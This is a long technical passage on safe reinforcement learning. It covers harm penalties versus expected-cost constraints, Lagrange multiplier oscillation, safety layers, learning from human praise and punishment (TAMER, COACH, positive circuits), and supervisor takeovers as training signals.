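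In a neural network, the damage can also spread to the estimates for other states. *Safe Value Functions* assumes exact values, and it is an open question whether any finite penalty guarantees safety when a network approximates them. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) gives an example from a small grid where the agent must avoid water. After early failures, a deep Q-network rated every state as risky, and the agent moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start. When the researchers gave the network information about how safe each state was, it learned the best policy.

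Massiani and colleagues expected such problems and advised choosing the smallest penalty that is large enough to prevent harm. Engineers who can't calculate it usually try several values or let a program adjust the penalty during training. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) compared penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for breaking a constraint under standard training. The agent with a penalty of 0.1 had the highest return, about 5% more than the agent without a penalty.

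A larger penalty may also fail to make an agent keep its distance from danger. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), an agent had to steer past pillars. The researchers raised the collision penalty from 0.2 to 5 and then to 10, and trained ten agents with each. The agents' clearance from the pillars improved only partly and unreliably, whereas an added reward based on a potential produced a safety margin in every training run. This is roughly what the theorem implies, because once the best policy avoids collisions, a larger penalty doesn't change its return, however close it passes to the pillars. Random moves during training make a narrow pass risky, which may explain why the larger penalties had some effect. A designer who wants a margin has to reward distance from obstacles or penalise closeness to them.

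A penalty also cannot replace a reward for the task. In *RLVP* (2026), training with a penalty and no reward for the outcome reduced task success to zero in every run.

Teaching the task first can make a large penalty easier to learn from. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared another method with baselines that penalised the agent by 1 or 1,000 for leaving the safe states. For a simulated four-rotor drone, the researchers started the penalised training from a policy that could already follow a flight path, to avoid poor exploration at the beginning.

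## Should harm be a penalty in the reward or a separate constraint?

A large enough penalty can work as well as a constraint if no harm is acceptable. If some harm is acceptable, a constraint lets the designer set the amount directly, while a penalty sets only how much reward the agent loses for each unit of harm. A courier company, for example, may know how many trampled flower beds it can tolerate in a day but not how many points to deduct for each one. The drawback of a constraint is that the training program has to find the right penalty itself, and its estimate often swings between too high and too low.

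### A limit on expected cost

In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent gets two numbers after each move: a reward and a cost that measures harm. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard reference. The designer sets a limit d, and the problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R(π) is the expected return of policy π and J_C(π) is its expected total cost.

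The usual way to solve this is to combine both quantities in one formula, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

λ is the Lagrange multiplier, and it can't be negative. Suppose an opponent chooses λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can lower L without bound by raising λ. If the policy stays within the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to the return. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the best policy within the limit.

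For any fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the agent only has to maximise J_R − λJ_C. This is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty of λ for each unit of cost. The program alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the penalty:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

Here η is a step size. The multiplier λ rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls while it is below the limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of violating the constraint.

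### Why the multiplier overshoots

Suppose a robot makes 100 deliveries a day and can take a shortcut across a flower bed on each one. The shortcuts save between 0 and 10 points, spread evenly, and the limit is 20 crossings a day. With a penalty of λ per crossing, a fully trained robot takes only the shortcuts that save more than λ, so it makes 100 − 10λ crossings. The right λ is therefore 8, which gives 20 crossings.

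The robot needs time to adapt, however. Assume that each round of training moves it halfway from its current number of crossings to the number that suits the new λ. With η = 0.1 and λ starting at 0, the first three updates are:

| Update | Crossings before | New λ | Crossings that suit this λ | Crossings after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 + 0.1 × 80 = 8 | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | 60 | 8 + 0.1 × 40 = 12 | 0 | 30 |
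| 3 | 30 | 12 + 0.1 × 10 = 13 | 0 | 15 |

The first update happens to set the multiplier λ to the right value. But the robot still makes 60 crossings in the next round, so λ keeps rising. By the time the crossings fall below 20, λ is 13, and it takes four more updates to fall back to 8. Meanwhile the robot has almost stopped using shortcuts, so λ goes on falling to about 7.2. After the ninth update, the robot makes 24 crossings and is over the limit again.

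*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes the same pattern in robot training, where agents behave unsafely while the multiplier λ is too small and too cautiously once it has grown too large. Solving for λ exactly after each round would make the swings worse. For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is linear in λ, so the exact solution is 0 if the cost is below the limit and the highest value allowed if it is above. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes an update that avoids these jumps.

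*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) took an earlier remedy from control engineering. The standard multiplier adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. The paper added one term for the current violation and another for how fast the cost is changing. In the flower-bed example, adding a tenth of the current excess to the penalty is enough. The crossings fall below 20 after the third update, as before, but then approach 20 from below without exceeding it again.

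Oscillation is still a problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a more elaborate controller to reduce it further, but this has been tested only in simulation so far. Other methods train a network to give each state its own multiplier. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this makes the oscillation worse, partly because the network can wrongly penalise safe areas near hazards.

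### When a fixed penalty gives the same answer

A designer who knew the right multiplier could use it as a fixed penalty from the start. In the example, a penalty of 8 per crossing leads to 20 crossings, but a penalty of 7 leads to 30 and a penalty of 9 leads to 10. If every shortcut saved the same 4 points, no fixed penalty would work. The robot would take every shortcut at a penalty below 4 and none above 4, and at exactly 4 it would have no reason to prefer 20 crossings to any other number.

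The designer can avoid this sensitivity by penalising only the cost above the limit:

κ × max(0, J_C − d)

With the original shortcuts, going from 20 crossings to 21 saves just under 8 points. If the weight κ is 8 or more, the penalty for the extra crossing exceeds that saving, so the robot stops at 20. Optimisation theorists have studied such penalties, called exact penalties, since the 1960s. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) applied them to constrained policy updates in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They proved that the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions if κ is at least as large as the optimal multiplier.

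The exact penalty works because its slope jumps from 0 to κ at the limit. A squared penalty, κ × max(0, J_C − d)², has a slope of 0 at the limit, so it barely penalizes the first small violation, and the robot always goes over. With weights of 1, 10 and 100, the robot averages about 23.8, 20.4 and 20.04 crossings, and only an infinite weight would bring the average down to 20. A logarithmic barrier, which grows without bound as the average number of crossings approaches the limit, stops the robot slightly short instead, and designers have to make it ever steeper to close the gap.

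If the limit on harm is 0, any harm is above the limit, so an ordinary penalty for each unit of harm is already exact. This is consistent with the result that a finite penalty, if it is above a certain threshold, is enough to keep an agent out of failure states. If the limit is above 0, the program has to estimate the total harm to determine whether the penalty applies, so the designer can't just write the penalty into the reward for each move.

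A very large penalty weight κ still causes problems in practice. The program estimates the effect of a new policy from data that the old policy collected, and Zhang and colleagues showed that the worst-case error of this estimate grows in proportion to κ. They therefore increased κ gradually, or rescaled the learning signal so that one fixed value of κ worked across tasks.

A further difficulty with neural networks is that a weighted sum may miss the constrained answer whatever the weight. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) illustrates this with a small problem: minimise cos x for x between 0° and 90°, while keeping sin x below a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the answer is 30° and the multiplier is about 0.58. But the weighted sum cos x + c sin x is lowest at 90° for any weight c below 1 and at 0° for any weight above 1, so no weight gives 30°. Penalising only the excess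 over the limit works here, but only if the weight is above 1.73, three times the multiplier. Weighted sums fail in this way where the curve of best available trade-offs is not convex, and designers rarely know its shape in advance. An adaptive multiplier found the right answer at every limit tested, provided the update also responded strongly enough to the current violation.

### Choosing a limit or choosing a weight

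A limit is in the same units as the harm, such as crossings per day, while a penalty weight only has meaning relative to the other rewards, which can make it hard to tune. Ramirez and colleagues wanted to remove at least half of a neural network's connections, and had to train it seven times to find a weight that came within one percentage point of that target. In another task, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of the fixed weights they tried hit the target, but the adaptive multiplier did, even with step sizes that differed by orders of magnitude.

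They also argue that a limit makes developers more accountable. In the example, raising the limit from 20 crossings to 30 has the same effect as lowering the penalty from 8 to 7, but it openly changes the requirement, while lowering the penalty looks like routine tuning.

These experiments did not involve agents, and the argument applies only to firm requirements. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties may suit preferences better, and that a model can meet a limit on its training data but break it on new data. In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026) note that penalty methods without a multiplier have fewer settings, are simpler to program and avoid the delay of updating a multiplier. Their method uses a squared penalty to make an agent explore widely within a limit, and they proved that its final policy comes close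 to the best result and to meeting the limit. Some guarantees for multiplier methods cover only the average over training, so rounds under the limit can offset rounds over it, and the final policy may still exceed it.

A limit on expected cost can also allow rare disasters. *Saute RL* (2022) measured costs while a simulated car learned to reach goals among hazards. With Stooke and colleagues' controller, the average cost was 13.7 per attempt, compared with 19.9 for an agent trained without safety measures. But the worst 1% of attempts had costs of at least 83, compared with 68 for the unrestricted agent. The paper's own method gives the agent its remaining cost budget as an input. It reduced the average to 0.22, and at least 99% of attempts had no cost, with about 5% less reward. A designer who cares about every attempt therefore needs a limit on the cost of each attempt rather than on the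 average.

### Tests on simulated robots

Belouadah and colleagues tried to shorten the multiplier's delay by adding a squared penalty that applies only while the cost exceeds the limit. To avoid overshooting, the penalty is weaker where a small change in the policy changes the cost a lot. The multiplier handles whatever violation remains, so the penalty's weight doesn't have to be infinite.

They compared this method, CSPO, with 11 others on nine simulated robot tasks, training each five times with a cost limit of 25 per attempt. The table gives rewards from the last 100 rounds of training on four of the tasks, with costs in brackets:

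| Task | Standard multiplier | Stooke and colleagues' controller | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reaching goals | 21.78 (22.0) | 6.36 (25.1) | 23.79 (23.7) |
| Point robot, pressing buttons | 9.05 (24.1) | 1.39 (24.0) | 10.15 (24.4) |
| Car, reaching goals | 27.70 (26.8) | 6.23 (24.6) | 27.11 (24.0) |
| Two-legged runner with a speed limit | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,798 (24.2) | 2,008 (15.5) |

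On all four navigation tasks, CSPO earned the most reward of any method that stayed within the limit, though the margin was sometimes small. Another method that combines a multiplier with a squared penalty, as CSPO does, scored 23.12 on the first task. Several other methods did better than CSPO for the runner. The controller from 2020 kept costs close to the limit on the three navigation tasks in the table but earned little reward, so controlling the cost well does not guarantee that the agent learns the task.

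A fixed penalty can be safer than an adaptive one when the limit is 0. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* compared penalties of 1 and 1,000 per unsafe step with a multiplier method and a new method that guarantees safety. One robot had to follow a winding path while staying in its lane, and a four-rotor drone had to fly a loop below a ceiling. Both paths deliberately went outside the safe area. The researchers trained each method ten times and tested every resulting policy on 1,000 attempts:

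| Method | Lane robot: safe attempts | Lane robot: sideways error | Drone: safe attempts | Drone: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Penalty of 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Adaptive multiplier, limit 0 | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| Provably safe method | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

The large penalty was far safer than the adaptive multiplier, perhaps because the multiplier had not risen far enough by the end of training. But robots trained with the large penalty followed the paths less closely than those trained with the provably safe method. The provably safe method was also the only one of the four with no violations by the drone.

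### Replacing unsafe actions

The provably safe method prevents harm with a final safety layer instead of relying on the agent to weigh harm against reward. Using a known model of how the robot moves, it first trains a backup policy that steers the robot to a small region where a simple controller can keep it safe. If a proposed action would leave the backup policy unable to do this, the layer substitutes the nearest action that would not. When the researchers removed the layer from the trained drone policy, none of its attempts were safe. Adding the layer only after training made every attempt safe, but the errors were 41% to 45% larger than when the drone had trained with it.

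Such safeguards prevent harm during training, but they can keep the agent from learning from its mistakes. Suppose a safeguard caps a robot's acceleration at 3. Proposals of 4 and 9 both become 3 and earn the same reward, so the agent can't learn that 4 was closer to being safe. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the square of the correction. With a weight of 0.5, the proposal of 4 loses 0.5 points and the proposal of 9 loses 18. The safeguard already prevents harm, so the penalty's purpose is to teach the agent to propose lower accelerations.

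The researchers tested four penalty weights on four tasks with two algorithms: A2C, which keeps its policy random, and TD3, which learns a single action for each state. They trained each combination seven times. These are some of the average returns, where numbers closer to 0 are better:

| Task and algorithm | No penalty | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
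| Balancing a pendulum, A2C | −177.1 | −32.9 | −24.6 | −114.2 | −156.4 |
| Balancing a pendulum, TD3 | −11.5 | −13.2 | −29.3 | −23.3 | −45.5 |
| Steadying a drone, TD3 | −49.4 | −49.8 | −43.8 | −43.3 | −42.8 |
| Navigating past obstacles, A2C | −19.5 | −22.0 | −41.3 | −50.2 | −56.1 |

With A2C on the pendulum, a weight of 0.5 reduced the average number of corrections from 170 to less than 1. TD3 already needed almost no corrections there, and the penalty only made its results worse. In the navigation task, an obstacle always lay between the start and the goal, so the best safe route passed close to it. The penalty reduced A2C's return at every weight, and at a weight of 2 the safeguard intervened 100 times on average, up from 57. Results varied widely between runs, so the small differences in the table mean little. Still, a penalty that helps one learner can clearly hurt another.

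Designers can also build the safeguard into the policy, so that the learning algorithm can calculate how each correction depends on the proposed action. For A2C this makes no difference. For TD3 it worsened results on three of the four tasks, because the calculation gives no signal in the direction of the correction. Extra training terms for unsafe proposals fixed this, and the best of these versions did at least as well as TD3 with the ordinary penalty. But training took 3.5 to 12.5 times as long.

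### A separate learner for punishment

Another approach leaves harm in the reward signal but learns about it separately. In MaxPain and its successors, the program splits every reward r into a positive part, max(r, 0), and a negative part, min(r, 0). One set of action values, Q⁺, learns from the positive part in the usual way. A second set, Q⁻, learns from the negative part and assumes the most painful choice at every later step:

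Q⁻(s,a) = E[ min(r, 0) + γ min Q⁻(s′,a′) ]

On the six-square floor, the pain values (Q⁻) reflect the danger of moving from A to B, but ordinary Q-values don't. The worst next move from B is into the pit, which has a value of −1, so with γ = 0.9 the move from A to B has a pain value of 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9. Its dead-end value would be 0, because dead-end values are calculated using the best later choices. Q⁻ therefore measures how close danger is, even when the agent can easily avoid it.

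In the earlier versions, the two learners interacted only when the agent combined their advice to choose an action. Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, let each one shape what the other learns. The reward-seeking policy chooses an action with a probability proportional to

(its probability under the pain-avoiding policy) × e^(ηQ⁺)

Suppose the pain-avoiding policy gives a direct route 10% and a detour 90%, and the second factor is three times as large for the direct route. The weights are then 0.3 and 0.9, so the agent takes the direct route 25% of the time. A larger η gives reward more influence. Early in training, one policy can put too much probability on one action and keep the other policy from learning about alternatives, so the researchers mix each policy with random choice.

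The researchers tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot in three mazes, with a reward of 5 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.5 for each collision. Over five runs, an ordinary deep Q-network took the longest routes and collided most often. Separate learners without the new link reduced collisions quickly. Linking them made the collision rate steadier, especially in the hardest maze, but slightly slowed learning at first. However, the researchers tuned their method for these tests and took the settings for the other methods from earlier studies. They also did not compare it with any constrained method.

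Wang and Uchibe say that constrained learning aims to prevent failures, while their method learns from them. Their method therefore suits simulators better than places where a collision does real damage. The split between positive and negative rewards also depends on where the designer sets zero. Subtracting 5 from every reward in the maze would leave the reward-seeking learner with no positive rewards.

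## What do human teachers mean when they punish an agent?

People who train an agent with praise and punishment mostly use them to tell it whether it did the right thing. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats them as numerical rewards and maximizes their total, so the agent may pace back and forth forever to collect praise. Researchers have therefore designed learning rules that treat feedback as a judgement of the agent's behaviour.

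### Baking a cake with Sophie

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The robot could turn, pick things up, put them down and use one object on another, in a kitchen with about 10,000 possible states. It learned by Q-learning. Participants could not give it orders, but they could drag the mouse up to send a reward or down to send a penalty, each of up to 1. They could also click on an object to show that the reward or penalty was about it. A disaster such as putting the eggs in the oven ended the attempt with an automatic penalty.

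All but one participant succeeded, though they didn't use feedback strictly as a reward signal. On average, 69.8% of their feedback was positive, and most people gave more praise than punishment even in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was behaving correctly. Some said they thought the robot would learn better that way. Thomaz and colleagues also suspected that people stopped punishing because a Q-learner shows no immediate reaction to punishment.

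Many participants gave feedback in advance. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf, apparently meaning that the robot should pick it up next. Q-learning credited that reward to the robot's previous action instead. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* (2012) reports the same habit in informal tests and compares it to the alarm in an adult's voice when a child walks towards a dangerous street. In a companion paper also called *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) changed the robot so that it could accept guidance as well as feedback, and learning improved significantly. MacQuarrie (2012), summarizing their later journal article, reports that the number of actions needed fell by 39%.

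Participants also changed their methods as they came to understand the learner. They sent more messages per action as training went on, and several explained that they noticed their feedback was working. Many tried attaching messages to objects but stopped when they realized it made no difference.

Trainers in other experiments have also favored praise. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, reviewed the feedback of 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive the underpowered car in Mountain Car. Forty-five gave more positive than negative feedback, and one gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents could not clear ten lines in a game, but their trainers still gave them mostly praise.

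But the size of the bias depends on the circumstances. According to MacQuarrie, the bias evened out when people could also reward the robot directly, separately from the general situation. Some evidence suggests that the balance of praise and criticism shifts with how cute people find a robot. In a later experiment with virtual dogs, people who judged every possible move in a small grid, good and bad, used praise and punishment about equally.

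### Undoing the last move

Teachers praise an agent to get it to repeat an action, but when they punish it, they mean that the action was wrong and usually also that the situation now needs to be put right. Thomaz (2006), in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, built this second meaning into a cake-baking robot. After a penalty larger than 0.25, the robot updated its estimates as usual and then reversed its last action if it could. For example, it put down an object it had just picked up, or turned back the way it had come. It could not reverse actions that used one object on another, such as putting flour in the bowl.

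Ninety-seven people trained the robot over the internet, some with the ordinary version and some with the version that undid its mistakes. The averages were:

| | Ordinary | With undo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 6.9 | 4.4 | −37% |
| Failed attempts before the first success | 6.4 | 3.9 | −40% |
| Actions before the first success | 209 | 165 | −21% |
| Actions in the whole of training | 256 | 224 | −12% |
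| Different states visited | 48 | 42 | −13% |

The reduction in total actions could be due to chance, but the other differences were statistically significant. The main benefit was fewer disasters, which matters more for a real robot than for one in a game. Whitehead's theoretical learner also undid penalised moves, but its critic never made a mistake.

Seeing the robot react may also have changed how people taught. According to MacQuarrie, participants were less likely to feel that the robot was ignoring their punishments. The experiment can't separate this effect from the benefit of the reversal itself.

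Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal's *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback* describes negative feedback as being about both past and future actions. Thomaz had also tried another version of the idea on a physical robot called Leonardo. If the teacher said "no" when Leonardo finished demonstrating a task, the robot waited for the teacher to lead it through the rest. It then used the corrected performance as a new example of the task.

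### Positive circuits

Suppose a trainer on the six-square floor gives the robot +1 for every step along the safe route and −0.5 for every step back. The robot can then walk between squares B and C forever and gain 0.5 on each round trip. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit. The same fault made Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle go round in circles, except that here a person creates it one message at a time.

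Whether the robot falls for it depends on the discount factor γ. From square C, stepping down into the goal earns 1 and ends the attempt. Stepping back to B and then forward again, for ever, is worth

(γ − 0.5)/(1 − γ²)

With γ = 0.5 the loop is worth 0, so the robot finishes. With γ = 0.9 it is worth 2.1, and the robot never finishes. The behavior changes at about γ = 0.82. With γ = 0.99 the loop is worth 24.6, so the trainer would have to give more than 24.6 for reaching the goal to make the robot finish.

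A penalty of 1 for each step back would break the loop, just as potential-based shaping subtracts reward when the agent loses progress. But a trainer who finds a backward step only mildly annoying has no reason to make the penalty equal the reward for a step forward, unless the trainer thinks of them as sums of money.

### Incentive or message?

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, used this kind of positive circuit to test what people expect of a learner. Teachers who intend their feedback as an incentive should avoid creating positive circuits, or remove them once a learner starts to exploit them, while teachers who intend it as a message about which actions are right have no reason to do either.

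A learner that treats feedback as evidence of what the teacher wants starts with a list of possibilities and updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule. Suppose one of four moves is right, each is equally likely, and a teacher is nine times as likely to praise a right move as a wrong one. After one word of praise, the probability that the praised move is right rises from 25% to 9/(9 + 3) = 75%. More praise raises it further, but the learner doesn't treat praise as a reward to maximize, so it gains nothing by repeating a loop of moves to collect more.

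In the experiments, people trained virtual dogs on a three-by-three grid. The dog had to walk from the bottom left corner up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, without entering the garden that filled the other four squares. After each step, the trainer could respond on a scale that ran from a mild electric shock through scolding, silence and praise to a few treats. If a dog walked almost to the house, cut down through the garden and returned to the start, four of its steps would look right and two would look wrong.

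*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reports the full series of experiments. In the first, 39 people judged single steps by 24 different dogs. With a shock coded as −1 and treats as +1, the six-step loop earned an average of 1.20. Asked which combinations a dog would accept, 35 of the 39 thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. Thirty-six people had created at least one loop that, by their own answers, a dog would want to repeat.

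About two-fifths of these trainers rewarded right steps and punished wrong ones. Another two-fifths rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, so a dog could earn praise just by walking up and down the path. Most of this second group had mentioned the house when describing the task, so they probably hadn't misunderstood it. Ho and colleagues suggest that these trainers may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go.

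Shocks and biscuits might seem more like incentives than praise does, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 80 new people. Half could use only physical consequences, and the other half could use only words. The circuits appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people in the first group and 35 of the 40 in the second.

Trainers might still be planning to withdraw the rewards later. In two further experiments, people trained a single dog that was programmed to improve regardless of their feedback. They did reduce their praise, but slowly. After two days of perfect behaviour, the six-step loop still earned the dog 0.67 on average. After seven perfect days it earned 0.19, too little to distinguish from 0, although people still rewarded each correct step.

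The hardest test used dogs that actually learned from the feedback. In each of three experiments, 180 people trained either a learner that treated feedback as a message or one of several learners that tried to maximise it as reward. People in every group taught the dog to stay on the path. Those with message-based learners also taught it to enter the house, but those with reward-maximising learners often failed because the dog kept going back for more praise. The trainers did not reduce the rewards for intermediate steps in response, and in the first experiment they gave slightly larger ones to the learners that were best at exploiting them. The third experiment replaced the dog with a virtual four-year-old who had to avoid a white carpet on the way to the bathroom, and it had the same outcome.

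Simulated teachers successfully taught all the reward-maximising learners by punishing backward steps and saving their large reward for the house. People didn't adopt that strategy in the ten short training days they had.

The results could also mean that people do think of feedback as an incentive, but assume that the learner doesn't look ahead. Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, showed that a simple message-based learner can be mathematically the same as a Q-learner with a discount factor of 0. They recruited 791 people to teach Q-learners to walk home along a corridor of four squares. A perfect teacher with full knowledge of the learner would need 11 steps on average, whatever the learner's discount factor. People did fairly well when the discount factor was small and the step size large,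 though still worse than the perfect teacher.

The answers about scolding and praise count against this explanation, since people expected the dog to put up with two scoldings for the sake of later praise. But they may express one view of dogs when asked and teach according to another. The two explanations lead to much the same advice for someone designing a learner, which is to avoid adding up a person's praise over long periods.

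### How far ahead should the agent look?

Knox and Stone tested that advice by having people train an agent to navigate a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Trainers pressed one key to send +1 and another to send −1. The agent learned to predict this feedback and treated its predictions as rewards when planning its moves. Its discount factor was 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1.

Of the 42 people whose results counted, 35 had created at least one positive circuit. Agents that gave more weight to future reward learned the task less often. At every discount factor, the agents that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of praise to punishment than any of those that did. Trainers partly adapted. With discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most punished more than they praised, and one trainer whose agent had a discount factor of 0.9 remarked that only the punishment key seemed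 to work. So people can overcome their bias towards praise when a learner responds badly to it.

A similar test used feedback recorded from 19 people who had trained agents in Mountain Car. All 19 sets led to the worst possible score with a discount factor of 1, and 18 did with a factor of 0.99. But those people had trained agents that did not look ahead, and they might have taught a far-sighted agent differently.

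Much of the trouble arises because reaching the goal ends the attempt, and the agent can then earn no more praise. Knox and Stone therefore repeated the grid experiment as a continuing task, in which reaching the goal returned the agent to the start and counted as one more move in an endless series. On the six-square floor, pacing between B and C earns an average of 0.25 per move, while completing the four-move route and starting again earns an average of 1, so the robot earns more by finishing.

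This removed most of the difference between the discount factors. Agents did about equally well at every value below 1, and best at 0.99. A later run of the 0.99 version with 22 new trainers also went well.

Looking further ahead also helped agents handle unfamiliar situations, because they had learned where to go, while the others had mostly learned which moves their trainers liked. Of the 19 agents that had learned the task with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 could reach the goal from all ten squares off the usual route. When the researchers blocked the route near its end, 9 of the 19 found another way. Only two agents with other discount factors did so, and neither had a discount factor below 0.9.

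The method may be hard to extend to large tasks. The agent recalculated the value of every square about 40 times per move, which is feasible with 30 squares but not with millions. A version that concentrated on squares near the agent's current position learned significantly less well. Its estimates started at 0, so praise soon raised the values of visited squares above those of unvisited ones. A penalty for each step has the opposite effect. With a pit added to the grid, the continuing task with full recalculation again gave the best results.

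### TAMER

Knox and Stone's earlier method, TAMER, avoids positive circuits by not looking ahead at all. It has three parts. The first estimates which actions the feedback refers to, because people take time to react. If a press of the +1 key is 70% likely to refer to the last action and 30% likely to refer to the one before, those actions get credits of 0.7 and 0.3. The second part trains a model on these credits to predict the feedback for any action in any state, including states the trainer has not yet seen the agent visit. The third picks the action with the highest predicted feedback.

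At square C, such a robot compares the praise it expects for stepping down with the scolding it expects for stepping back, and steps down. It doesn't consider that stepping back would let it take another rewarded step. It can ignore the future because the trainer has already thought about it. A person praises the move towards the door because the robot should end up there.

TAMER therefore turns reinforcement learning into the simpler problem of predicting one number, and people have used it to teach agents in a short session. *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* describes what it calls the first time a physical robot was successfully taught purely by free-form human feedback. However, the trainer has to judge the moves in detail. If someone moves the goal or puts a chair in the way, the robot can't work out a new route because it has no destination to plan toward.

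### COACH

TAMER assumes that a given action in a given state deserves the same feedback throughout training. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people give feedback this way. They told participants that a virtual dog was already bad, alright or good at reaching a goal without crossing green squares. The bad dog walked straight through the green squares, the alright dog took a safe detour, and the good dog took the shortest safe route.

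Participants watched two attempts at the level they had been told to expect, and then every dog took the detour. On a scale from −50 to 50, the average feedback for the first step of the detour was:

| Earlier behaviour | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The same step earned praise from a dog that used to do worse and punishment from the others. MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that people judge an action against the learner's current policy. This matches a standard quantity in reinforcement learning, the advantage:

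A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the average value of the actions the agent would take in state s under its current policy. Suppose the bad, alright and good moves have values of 0, 5 and 10. The alright move then has an advantage of about 5 for a dog that nearly always makes the bad move, and about −5 for a dog that nearly always makes the good one.

Their algorithm, COACH, puts the trainer's feedback f directly in the place of the advantage in a policy-gradient update:

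θ ← θ + α f ∇log π(s,a)

Here θ represents the policy's parameters, α the step size, and the last term the direction of parameter change that makes the action more probable. If the trainer's messages equal the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum.

This also explains why trainers can stop giving feedback. As the agent learns to make a good move nearly every time, the move's advantage shrinks to 0, and COACH doesn't change the policy when it gets no feedback. A TAMER agent that counts silence as a rating of 0 will gradually lower its prediction for a move it has already mastered. MacGlashan and colleagues saw this kind of unlearning when they tried both methods on a wheeled robot.

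The robot learned five behaviours with COACH. It made a decision every 33 milliseconds from camera images, so it made 6 to 24 decisions in the 0.2 to 0.8 seconds a person takes to react. The program therefore applied each feedback message to a decision a fixed number of steps earlier, and with decreasing weight to the decisions before that.

The dog experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. An alright dog that takes its usual detour has an advantage of 0, yet people punished it by 18.3 on average. They also punished the good dog's lapse no more severely than the alright dog's ordinary performance, although the advantage formula predicts that they should. Trainers seem to respond both to whether the dog is improving and to whether it is doing what they asked. Ho and colleagues found that praise declines as a dog improves, which fits the comparison with earlier behaviour.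 But Thomaz and colleagues saw people give feedback more often as training went on, so the frequency and strength of feedback may change in different ways.

The evidence for positive circuits is firmer, because they appeared with new participants, different scales and different learners. But much of it comes from overlapping groups of researchers, and the 2015 and 2019 papers on dog training share their first results, so those aren't two independent tests. Nearly all the trainers were also strangers to their pupils and taught online for a short time.

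### Feedback without a button

A trainer who has to rate hundreds of moves gets tired, so some researchers try to use reactions that people produce anyway. When people see a machine make a mistake, their brain activity changes in a characteristic way within a few tenths of a second. Electrodes on the scalp can detect this change, called an error-related potential. In 2025 Suzie Kim and colleagues used it as part of the reward for a simulated robot arm that had to move objects past obstacles. The arm learned about as well as it did with a detailed reward the researchers had written by hand.

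A brain signal indicates that something looked wrong but not what the robot should have done, and detectors make mistakes. Suppose a detector is right 80% of the time and a robot errs in 10 of 100 moves. The detector will penalise 8 of the 10 errors and 18 of the 90 good moves, so about 69% of the penalties will fall on good behaviour. That share rises as the robot improves, because more of its moves are good.

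Facial expressions and other unplanned reactions are also hard to use alone. A researcher interviewed by Robohub found learning from implicit feedback so difficult that the project now combines it with "good job" and "bad job" buttons. People also stop the robot or take over the controls without being asked for a rating, which at least shows which moment they objected to.

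## Can a teacher's intervention serve as the penalty?

A supervisor's decision to take over the controls can serve as a penalty, even if the supervisor's next actions are a poor example to copy. People can often see that a robot is going wrong without knowing how best to correct it. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) presents a training method that uses takeovers as its only signal, so the supervisor doesn't have to rate any moves. But people also take over late, needlessly or out of habit, and the robot learns from those takeovers too.

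### Avoiding takeovers or copying them

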